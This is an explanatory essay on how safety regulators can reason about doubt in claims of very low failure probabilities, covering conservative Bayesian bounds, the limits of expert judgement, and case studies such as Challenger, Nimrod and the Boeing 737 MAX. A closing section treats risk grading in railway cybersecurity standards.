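Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example in which an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The assessor's expected pfd is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of this bound comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. If the applicant did more analysis and claimed 10⁻¹² with the same confidence, the bound would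 still be about 10⁻⁵, but halving the doubt to 0.5% would halve it.

A bound of this kind is often far above anyone's best estimate. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a new aircraft type whose probability of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight if the safety argument is correct. With 90% confidence in the argument, and no limit on the probability of a mishap if the argument is wrong, the bound for the first flight is about 0.1. Nobody expects one new aircraft type in ten to have a mishap on its first flight, but an assessor who wants a lower bound has to give a reason for ruling out the worst case.

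The method also exposes a weakness in an informal argument that people seem to have used at Sizewell B, which was that reasonable confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ let them treat a claim of 10⁻³ as certain. If the assessor can't set any q_H below 1, this step is justified only with at least 99.91% confidence in the 10⁻⁴ figure, because claiming a more cautious number doesn't remove the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

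### What does accident-free use add?

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight. This upper bound falls as the model operates without accidents.

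Suppose the new model then completes 500 flights safely. A model with an accident probability of 10⁻² would do this only about 0.7% of the time, so the chance that this is a bad model falls from 10% to about 0.07%. If 10⁻² were the only alternative to 10⁻⁷, the risk on the next flight would now be about 7 × 10⁻⁶. But a bad model might instead crash on average once in 500 flights, which would give it a 37% chance of completing all 500 safely. The conservative method therefore uses the accident probability that now gives the highest risk. The resulting bound after 500 flights is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a twelfth of its starting value.

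Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give another example, with 80% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and no limit on how bad the system could be otherwise. Applying the 2011 formula to their figures gives these bounds:

| Demands without failure | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

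Given the assessor's 80% prior confidence, about 1,000 successful demands are enough to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. Someone who started by treating every possible pfd as equally likely would need about 10,000. The assessor's confidence therefore replaces about 9,000 successful demands, so an authority has good reason to ask where it came from.

However long the system runs, the bound never falls below the original claim of 10⁻⁵. The assessor didn't say how likely the pfd is to be lower than that, so the method assumes it is no lower.

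### Belief that there are no faults at all

An assessor can reach a bound below the original claim by giving some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the effect for an expert who is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 successful demands, the upper bound on the expected pfd is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ if the expert gives no probability to the system having no faults. The bound is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if 50 of the 90 percentage points are for a system with no faults, and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ if all 90 are. The successful demands also raise the expert's confidence that the system has no faults, from 50% to at least 67% in the 50-point case.

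It can be easier to believe that a program is perfect than that it fails only once in a billion hours, because the two claims rest on different evidence. An engineer might think that a short, simple program has a fair chance of being completely right because colleagues have checked every line and proved important properties. To believe in such a low failure rate for a program that surely contains mistakes, the engineer would have to explain why all of them are so unlikely to cause a failure. Careful development is meant to prevent and remove faults, so Littlewood and Strigini regard it as evidence for perfection but not as direct evidence for any particular failure rate.

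The computer scientist John Rushby thinks this explains why aircraft certification works. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, writes the chance of surviving n demands as

p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F)ⁿ

Here p_nf is the probability that the software has no faults, and p_F is the probability that it fails on a given demand if it has faults. The second term shrinks towards zero over the life of an aircraft type, which Rushby puts at 100 million to a billion flights, but the first term stays the same. If p_nf is 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance that the software never fails, however many flights there are.

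Failure-free experience raises this figure. If the type has already made 10 million of its 100 million flights without a software failure, the worst-case chance of completing the other 90 million without one is about 93%. Rushby considers such results good enough for certification, and says that no other analysis gives a credible scientific account of how certification works in practice. A critic could reply that a chance of up to about 7% is still large for a catastrophic failure, which nobody is supposed to expect during the life of the type.

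The same idea can also be applied to backup systems. Sizewell B has a complicated primary protection system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired secondary system. Littlewood suggests estimating a pfd for the primary system and a probability of being perfect for the secondary. If these are 10⁻⁴ and 99%, and the primary system is no more likely to fail when the secondary is imperfect, the probability that both fail together is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶. This holds even if an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary does. Littlewood finds it more plausible that the primary system's failures are independent of whether the secondary is perfect than that two complicated programs fail independently.

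### Fall-back claims

Safety cases often contain evidence that seems unnecessary if the main argument is right. For example, an applicant may claim a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ and also show that it would be at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument were wrong. Strigini says that regulators like this extra evidence, and thinks they are right to.

In Strigini's airliner example, the bound for the first flight was 10⁻³. Suppose the manufacturer can now show that, if its main claim is wrong, there is a 95% chance that the accident probability is still no worse than 10⁻⁴. The bound becomes

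0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

The fall-back claim lowered the bound by a factor of about 17. If the manufacturer had put the same effort into improving its main claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the bound for the first flight would hardly have changed.

A fall-back claim helps most early in operation. After many thousands of safe flights, the record makes high accident probabilities implausible, so a claim that rules them out adds little. A stronger main claim helps in the long run because it lets the bound fall further. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) conclude in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* that fall-back evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bounds during early operation. This suggests that an authority should ask an applicant what would protect people if its main argument failed, instead of asking for a more precise probability.

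### Starting with a few

Companies often introduce a new aircraft or train gradually. Suppose a bad airliner model crashes once in 100 flights. If airlines put 200 of them into service together and each makes five flights a day, they can expect ten crashes on the first day. If they start with one aircraft and ground the model after the first crash, they will probably have only that crash. Starting with one aircraft limits the number of people exposed before anyone discovers the problem, though it doesn't make the first flight safer.

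Successful flights also justify flying more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. At each stage, the operator uses the record so far to conservatively estimate the chance that its vehicles will run without failure for a limited period. As the record grows, the estimate improves and the operator can put more vehicles on the road. An authority that followed this approach could approve a small fleet for a year without accepting a claim about the whole life of the model.

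Authorities and companies already monitor new systems and introduce them cautiously. In the 2024 slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini find it surprising that these precautions are not part of the formal approval process. An applicant argues for 10⁻⁹ and the authority accepts the argument, although both take precautions in case it is wrong. The proposed calculation would make the precautions part of the case for approval.

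Staged introduction works less well for rare failures. If a signalling fault causes an accident once in a million hours, a one-year trial on ten installations will probably end without an accident. The operator can learn more by recording near misses as well as accidents, provided that dangerous faults usually cause near misses first. A trial that runs only in summer also shows little about how well the system works in snow.

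The earlier record may no longer apply when the software or its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how that record can still provide some evidence when a self-driving vehicle moves to conditions where difficult situations are less common. In one example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle meets the target, and the vehicle then handles 200 situations in the new conditions without failing. Confidence rises to 84.4% with no earlier record, and to about 89.9% with 1,000 successes in the old conditions. More successes in the old conditions would add almost nothing.

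Test flights and trial runs without passengers can begin a safety record but seldom provide enough of one, so the first passengers may face a higher risk than later ones. They are unlikely to know this if the authority has told the public only about the 10⁻⁹ claim.

### Where does the confidence come from?

Conservative Bayesian inference makes a safety case depend less on subjective probability, but p_L is still somebody's belief. An applicant has the same reason to overstate p_L as to overstate its confidence.

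Disagreement about p_L matters less as successful demands accumulate. In the 2011 calculations for a claimed pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, two experts with 90% and 99% confidence in that claim start with bounds of 0.100 and 0.010, which fall to 5.39 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 successful demands. The Gamma priors at the beginning of this section stayed thousands of times apart, but the two experts agree about q_L and differ only in how much they trust it.

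For very low failure rates, the necessary record is much longer. Suppose an authority wants to bring the bound for a claim of 10⁻⁹ down to 2 × 10⁻⁹. It needs about 3.7 million demands without failure if it has 99% confidence in the claim, and about 80 million if it has 80% confidence. Someone with no prior opinion would need far more, about a billion, to support a figure of 10⁻⁹. Still, an applicant that persuades the authority to raise its confidence from 80% to 99% needs over 75 million fewer demands.

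Experts disagree about such figures. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 people familiar with safety systems to judge the same system, gave them extra information and let them discuss it. Three had strong doubts and gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it had reached SIL 2 or better, which for this kind of system means a pfd below 0.01. But their remaining doubt raised the expected pfd to about 0.01, the limit for SIL 2.

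An authority could apply the worst-case rule described earlier to the experts' different priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides mathematics for finding the worst case across a collection of Bayesian inference problems. The authority would still have to decide whether to include the three doubters' priors.

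Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini would like companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. If authorities had approved 200 comparable systems and later found that the safety claims for 10 of them were false, they could start with a p_L of about 95%, whatever the applicant believed. Such data might come from the orders that aviation authorities issue when they discover a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service.

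This would base p_L partly on a frequency, but someone would have to choose which systems are comparable. Littlewood and Strigini asked in their 1993 paper whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a computerised flight-control system, and if so, how similar. They knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

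## How far can expert estimates of rare accidents be trusted?

Even a calculation that allows for the possibility that a safety claim is wrong must start with someone's confidence in that claim. An authority has reason to give an expert's confidence extra weight only if experts forecast rare accidents better than other people do.

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) looked for evidence of this in several fields. They compared estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. Each guess is subjective, but the jar holds a definite number, so some guesses are closer than others. An "expert" can mean someone with qualifications and experience, or someone whose guesses are unusually close. Applicants and authorities usually choose people for their qualifications and experience, and hope that their estimates will also be accurate.

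### Information, understanding and skill

Rae and Alexander consider three reasons an expert might forecast better than a layperson. The expert might have private information, understand the causes better, or be good at forecasting in general.

Experts' private information seems to improve their estimates less than one would expect. In a 2002 experiment by Wright, insurance underwriters estimated death rates, which they saw regularly at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander say that even this small advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. There are few earlier major accidents to learn from, and they may not resemble the next one. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

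Understanding causes is more promising. An engineer who knows how steel bends under load can predict whether a new bridge will hold, even if nobody has built one like it. This knowledge helps most when a few physical laws from one field determine the result, as in modelling a fire, and least when nobody is sure what the model should include. A railway engineer can calculate how far a train will travel after the driver brakes, but has no such method for the chance that a tired technician will skip a brake test. Some researchers doubt that deep knowledge helps much even with simpler problems. J. Scott Armstrong argued in 1985 that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts but that further knowledge adds nothing.

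The evidence for general forecasting skill comes mainly from a competition in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who were especially good at predicting news events, particularly in politics. They may just have known more about current affairs. The organisers could identify them because events soon showed who was right, but reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to find the best forecasters of them in the same way.

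Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". That could include an engineer's opinion that a valve will stick in freezing weather, but it would not include an opinion that a whole signalling system will fail dangerously once in a billion hours.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reached a similar view from research in psychology. People learn to judge well when they see many cases, find out the right answers, and have evidence relevant to those answers. To judge from experience that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need to have seen several similar products convincingly achieve that rate. Strigini finds it more reasonable to trust an engineer who says that a product will *not* be that reliable, because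 the engineer may well have seen projects fall short. An authority could therefore reasonably give an expert's doubts more weight than the same expert's confidence.

The evidence against experts is also thin. Rae and Alexander describe a review of eight studies that compared experts with lay people, none of which measured whether anyone's risk estimates were accurate. The "experts" in one influential early study included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist. The main reason for caution is therefore the lack of evidence that experts can estimate the risk of rare accidents accurately.

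### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

When nobody knows how often an accident happens, researchers can still check whether separate experts' estimates agree. Agreement doesn't prove the estimates are right, but if two differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage site in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. Each team received the same documents, could visit the site once, and could ask its staff questions.

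Each team identified hazards using its own methods, and then all assessed the same 11 accidents. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The teams later repeated the exercise with common assumptions about, for example, pipe lengths and the number of deliveries. The table shows the lowest and highest estimates for six of the accidents.

| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
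|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻³ | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
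| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Many of the first differences had little to do with beliefs about how often equipment fails. For one pipeline, the teams' assumed lengths ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. The teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and considered different causes of failure.

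Common assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes, and an analyst with good access to a plant's staff could presumably avoid much of it. But common assumptions did little to reduce the disagreement about the unloading arms, and the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team raised its figure from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Lauridsen and colleagues say that the remaining differences were mostly one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures also show larger differences for the ship's arm and the truck's tank.

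The highest estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects a flange badly. The team found failure data only for the arm breaking, so it had to guess the other three, and those guesses largely determined the result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, but the exercise can't show whether the guesses were too high or the other teams had left something out.

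Differences this large can change what an authority allows. Dutch rules of the time limited the risk of death for someone living near a new chemical plant to one in a million per year. Five teams calculated comparable figures for the average distance at which the risk fell to this level: 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres. A house 1,000 metres away would have been too close according to three teams and far enough away according to the other two.

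Keith Miller, a retired oil industry safety engineer, cites this exercise and another European study in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer* (2022) as evidence that nobody can trust such results to within four orders of magnitude, and calls the analyses "effectively random number generators". His conclusion is too strong for the pipes, where the final estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed only by a factor of six. The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, and all put a rupture of the truck's tank among the least likely. This agreement supports Apostolakis's use of risk analysis to find the most important hazards more than it supports comparing a total with a legal limit.

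An authority may not be able to tell from one team's stated uncertainty how much other teams' estimates would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team gave a range around its estimate. The ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

If some experts are better than others, an authority could try to find out which. Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s, called the classical model. Each expert gives three values for an unknown quantity, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The experts give these values for the quantities of interest and for about a dozen calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know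 or will soon find out.

The model scores each expert's "statistical accuracy" on the calibration questions. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. As Cooke (2025) explains in *Wisdom or Madness*, the score is the probability of a difference from the expected proportions at least as large as the one observed. The usual calculation starts from

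x = 2n × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, and sᵢ and pᵢ are the observed and expected proportions in each of the four intervals. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least x. With 20 questions and five answers in each interval, x is about 20.4 and the score is about 0.0001. If the intervals instead contain 3, 7, 7 and 3 answers, the score is about 0.10. This expert would pass a conventional test at the 5% level, although their 90% ranges missed six of the 20 answers.

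*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of the 516 experts in 49 studies passed the 5% test. But most of the studies had at least one or two experts who passed, so finding them could be worthwhile.

The model also scores how narrow each expert's ranges are, because very wide ranges give little information. An expert's weight is the product of the accuracy and narrowness scores, and an inaccurate expert may get no weight. The model then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

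In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the method on 49 studies. They calculated the weights from about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and used the rest to compare the weighted average with one that gave every expert equal weight. The weighted average had the better combined score in 42 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its mean statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A safety authority might not want to accept lower statistical accuracy in exchange for narrower ranges, because a range that is too narrow can leave out a dangerous possibility.

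Weighting the experts unequally also reduced the typical error in single best estimates, but by only about 12% compared with equal weights. The typical error from averaging the experts' middle values was 1.65 times the error from the unequally weighted distributions and 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging whole distributions.

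In one calibration question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but both ways of combining their distributions gave a middle value close to 200.

A good score might only reflect luck, so Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. According to the 2019 draft, the real panel's average accuracy beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies. If the differences between experts were only luck, this should have happened in about two or three.

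### Does a good score carry over?

Bolger and Rowe (2015) think the model measures the wrong ability. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, they argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much, because it is so hard to measure how much someone knows about a subject. As Rae and Alexander explain the objection, calibration questions mostly test how well people express uncertainty. Someone who knows little about reactors but is good with probabilities could get more weight than a reactor engineer whose estimates are closer to the true values but whose ranges are too narrow.

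Cooke replied, in a paper also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that the weights are meant to reward calibration and that there is no reason to think good calibration won't carry over to the questions of interest. He complained that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts performed. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe said that only experimental evidence can settle the matter.

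The later results favour Cooke's view that a good score on some calibration questions carries over to others, but they don't show that it carries over to estimating the probability of a very rare failure. Calibration questions need known answers, such as the number of beef samples that tested positive. There is no such count of failures for signalling systems with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

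A simpler method is to average everyone's estimates equally. Rae and Alexander say this often works as well as anything more elaborate. They mention a review of more than thirty papers that used networks of conditional probabilities to combine expert opinions about shipping accidents. None of the papers provided evidence that this improved accuracy. Averaging works because some people's estimates are too high and others' too low, so the errors partly cancel. It can't correct for a fault that every engineer overlooks.

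Agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right. In data from 40 larger panels, Cooke (2025) found that experts who agreed with the others tended to be more accurate when the panel was accurate on the whole, and less accurate when it was not. An authority that sees five engineers agree on 10⁻⁶ would need to know whether the panel is accurate before counting their agreement as support for that figure.

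### Why might an honest applicant's estimate be too low?

Suppose a company considers nine designs, each with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Its engineers are unbiased, but their estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. They estimate three designs at 10⁻⁵, three at 10⁻⁴ and three at 10⁻³. If the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the company submits only the three designs estimated at 10⁻⁵. All the estimates the authority sees are then too low by a factor of ten, even though the company reported them honestly.

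The way engineers check their work can also bias their estimates. If an analysis gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the limit is 10⁻⁹, they have a reason to look for assumptions that were too cautious. If it gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, they have less reason to look for assumptions that weren't cautious enough. Each correction may be justified, but together they push the estimates down. The limit itself may also influence the engineers through anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little.

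Analysts can also leave out a hazard, which usually makes the total risk estimate too low. Strigini thinks engineers are fairly good at finding errors in a design, because they recognise the signs, but that omissions are hard to spot. Miller describes a plant where the risk model concentrated on the areas with the most equipment, but an explosion happened in a water treatment building in a corner of the site. Flammable liquid had got into the water system, and a heater in the building ignited the vapour.

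An independent analyst can miss hazards too, so the applicant's interest in approval explains only part of the problem. An applicant that underestimates the probability of a rare accident will probably never find out, unlike an oil company that overestimates how much oil a field holds.

This makes it hard to reward honest estimates. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of an accident over 20 years is 0.2%, but reports 0.002%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for an accident, 0 for no accident). A lower score is better.

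| Outcome | Score for reporting 0.2% | Score for reporting 0.002% |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.000004 | 0.0000000004 |
| Accident | 0.99600 | 0.99996 |

The engineer puts the chance of no accident at 99.8%, and if there is no accident, the false report scores better than the honest one. If there is an accident, the honest report scores better by only about 0.004. Other scoring methods penalize the false report much more heavily, but only if the accident happens.

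An authority could learn more by combining the records of many systems. Across 1,000 similar systems, honest reports of a 0.2% accident probability per system over 20 years would imply about two accidents, while reports of 0.002% would imply about 0.02. But the authority would have to wait years for the results, and most of the systems would already be running. Calibration questions don't solve this problem either, because an engineer can answer them well and still understate the one probability that the company's approval depends on.

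### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

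NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 39%. Two losses are too few to show whether the true risk was closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 200, but they are enough to reject the managers' figure. Some experts were about right in this case, but the authority would have had to work out which ones to believe.

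The managers underestimated a known danger. Engineers had repeatedly seen hot gas damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman thought that officials had "fooled themselves" by treating this damage as a sign of resilience because the shuttles had survived it. He also wrote that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, whether "for internal or external consumption". NASA decided for itself when to launch, so the managers' optimism can't be explained simply by a desire for an outside authority's approval.

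### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. According to Risktec's article on the review, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling.

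The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot duct and the refuelling equipment and prevented the accident.

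The review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames "incompetence, complacency and cynicism" and describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who assessed it therefore had little reason to search hard for dangers.

The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire, the earlier calculation would give 95% confidence only that the rate was below one in 100,000 hours. The record also covered different versions of the aircraft, because the design flaws that contributed to the accident dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. Flights before 1989 provided no evidence about the last flaw.

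The analysts had missed the main danger, so more accurate probabilities for the hazards in the safety case would not have prevented the accident. The analysts needed to examine the aircraft more carefully.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

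The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem. It had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but did not reproduce the faulty sensor or the other warnings it would set off. In the real emergencies, the crews faced several alarms at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

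Boeing also had a commercial reason to believe that pilots would cope, because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without extra simulator training.

Boeing knew that MCAS could activate by mistake, and its estimate of how often the sensor would fail could have been accurate. But it made a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond, and that assumption determined which safety requirements applied. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule on single failures would have stopped it from relying on one sensor, however reliable. An authority that checked only the sensor's failure rate would have missed this problem.

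### Would words be safer than numbers?

Qualitative engineering judgement can also be wrong, so distrust of numerical estimates is not enough reason for authorities to rely on it instead. The Nimrod's reputation for being "safe anyway" was a qualitative judgement, and so was Boeing's view that pilots would cope. Applicants also have the same incentive to call an accident "improbable" as to give it a low probability.

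The seventh team in the ASSURANCE project avoided numerical probabilities. It counted the independent failures needed to cause each accident and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. The team ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely accidents, while four of the other six teams ranked it as the most likely or close to it. It ranked a rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely, while all six other teams ranked it among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, because it counts failures without considering how likely each one is. An accident that requires four common errors can be more likely than one that requires a single very rare failure.

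Expressing probabilities in words can also hide disagreement. The ASSURANCE teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and Rae and Alexander report that people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" very differently. If NASA's engineers and managers had all called the loss of a shuttle "unlikely", Feynman could not have seen that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

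Numbers can make an analysis look more reliable than it is. Rae and Alexander worry most about complicated methods that combine guesses in ways that hide where they came from. They would rather have experts explain the sources of danger, the protection against them and the quality of the evidence. An authority could ask for this explanation as well as a number, as Flage and colleagues recommend. It could then more easily notice when an estimate depended on guesses about a flange or on pilots reacting within a few seconds.

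Rae and Alexander acknowledge that an explanation alone would not satisfy many existing rules. If a regulation sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, somebody still has to say whether the system meets it.

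## How did railway security standards avoid estimating the probability of attack?

Railway engineers protecting signalling against hackers had no failure records or physical models for estimating the probability of an attack. A German standard published in 2015 avoided the need for an estimate by basing its requirements on which attackers a system must withstand. Later European and international standards mostly went back to grading how likely an attack is, although their drafters also tried to keep security separate from safety approval.

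### Why is an attack harder to predict than a breakdown?

A relay wears out at much the same rate whether or not its failure would be dangerous, whereas an attacker looks for the fault and the moment that will do the most damage. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin gives the example of a device that cuts off the electricity when it detects a dangerous leakage current. If experience shows that the device malfunctions once a year, the safety analysis relies on that figure. But an intruder who can cause the malfunction can cause it again the day after engineers reset the device, so it could then happen daily.

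An estimate can also become wrong suddenly. Suppose signalling software contains a flaw that nobody has found. The chance of harm is the chance that the triggering circumstances arise by accident, and it stays the same if someone finds the flaw but can't exploit it. Once someone has written a working exploit, which other people can buy or copy, the chance is far higher, even though the signalling hasn't changed. How much higher depends on who has the exploit, what they want and whether they can get access. Ladkin defends failure rates for software, as described earlier, but thinks engineers should not speak of the "probability" that someone will decide to attack.

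Braband gives similar reasons. Targeted attacks don't happen at random, and a risk assessment may change immediately when a new vulnerability becomes known. Railways also keep their equipment for a long time, and contracts usually require support for more than 25 years, so an estimate made at approval would have to remain valid through decades of such discoveries.

The absence of past attacks is weak evidence that future attacks are unlikely. In answers to webinar questions published by the EU Agency for Railways (ERA, 2022), a speaker who was asked about hackers compromising signalling to cause an accident replied that the likelihood "can be considered as low", based on the absence of previous incidents. Even if such attacks came at a constant rate, 30 years without one would give 95% confidence only that they happen less than once in ten years on average. There is also no reason to expect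 a constant rate, because attackers learn and signalling is moving onto ordinary computer networks.

A company can still act on its own estimate of the chance of attack. An authority would find that estimate even harder to check than an estimate of the chance of equipment failure, because an attack depends on the plans of people neither the company nor the authority knows.

### Ranking risks for a business

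Companies still have to decide which security problems to fix first. Many use a risk matrix, a table in which assessors grade how likely each incident is and how much harm it would do. The matrix in ISO 27005, an international standard on information security risk, has five grades for each. Braband reproduces a version based on the 2011 edition. It is equivalent to numbering the grades from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) and adding the two numbers.

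If the head of IT thinks an attack on the ticketing system is possible (2) and would have a high business impact (3), these add up to a risk of 5 out of 8. A consultant who gives the same impact score but thinks the attack is likely (3) gets 6. If an attack on staff email scores 3, both people will protect ticketing first, so the company doesn't need to settle who is right.

ISO 27005 uses the word "likelihood" instead of "probability". It lists ease of understanding as an advantage of grades of likelihood, and their dependence on a subjective choice of scale as a disadvantage. One manager may call an attack "possible" if it could happen once a year, while another may use the same word for an attack that could happen once in 30 years. Economists can also estimate likelihood without asking an authority to approve anything. KPMG's *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario*,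 a study of the British network, has a chapter on likelihood.

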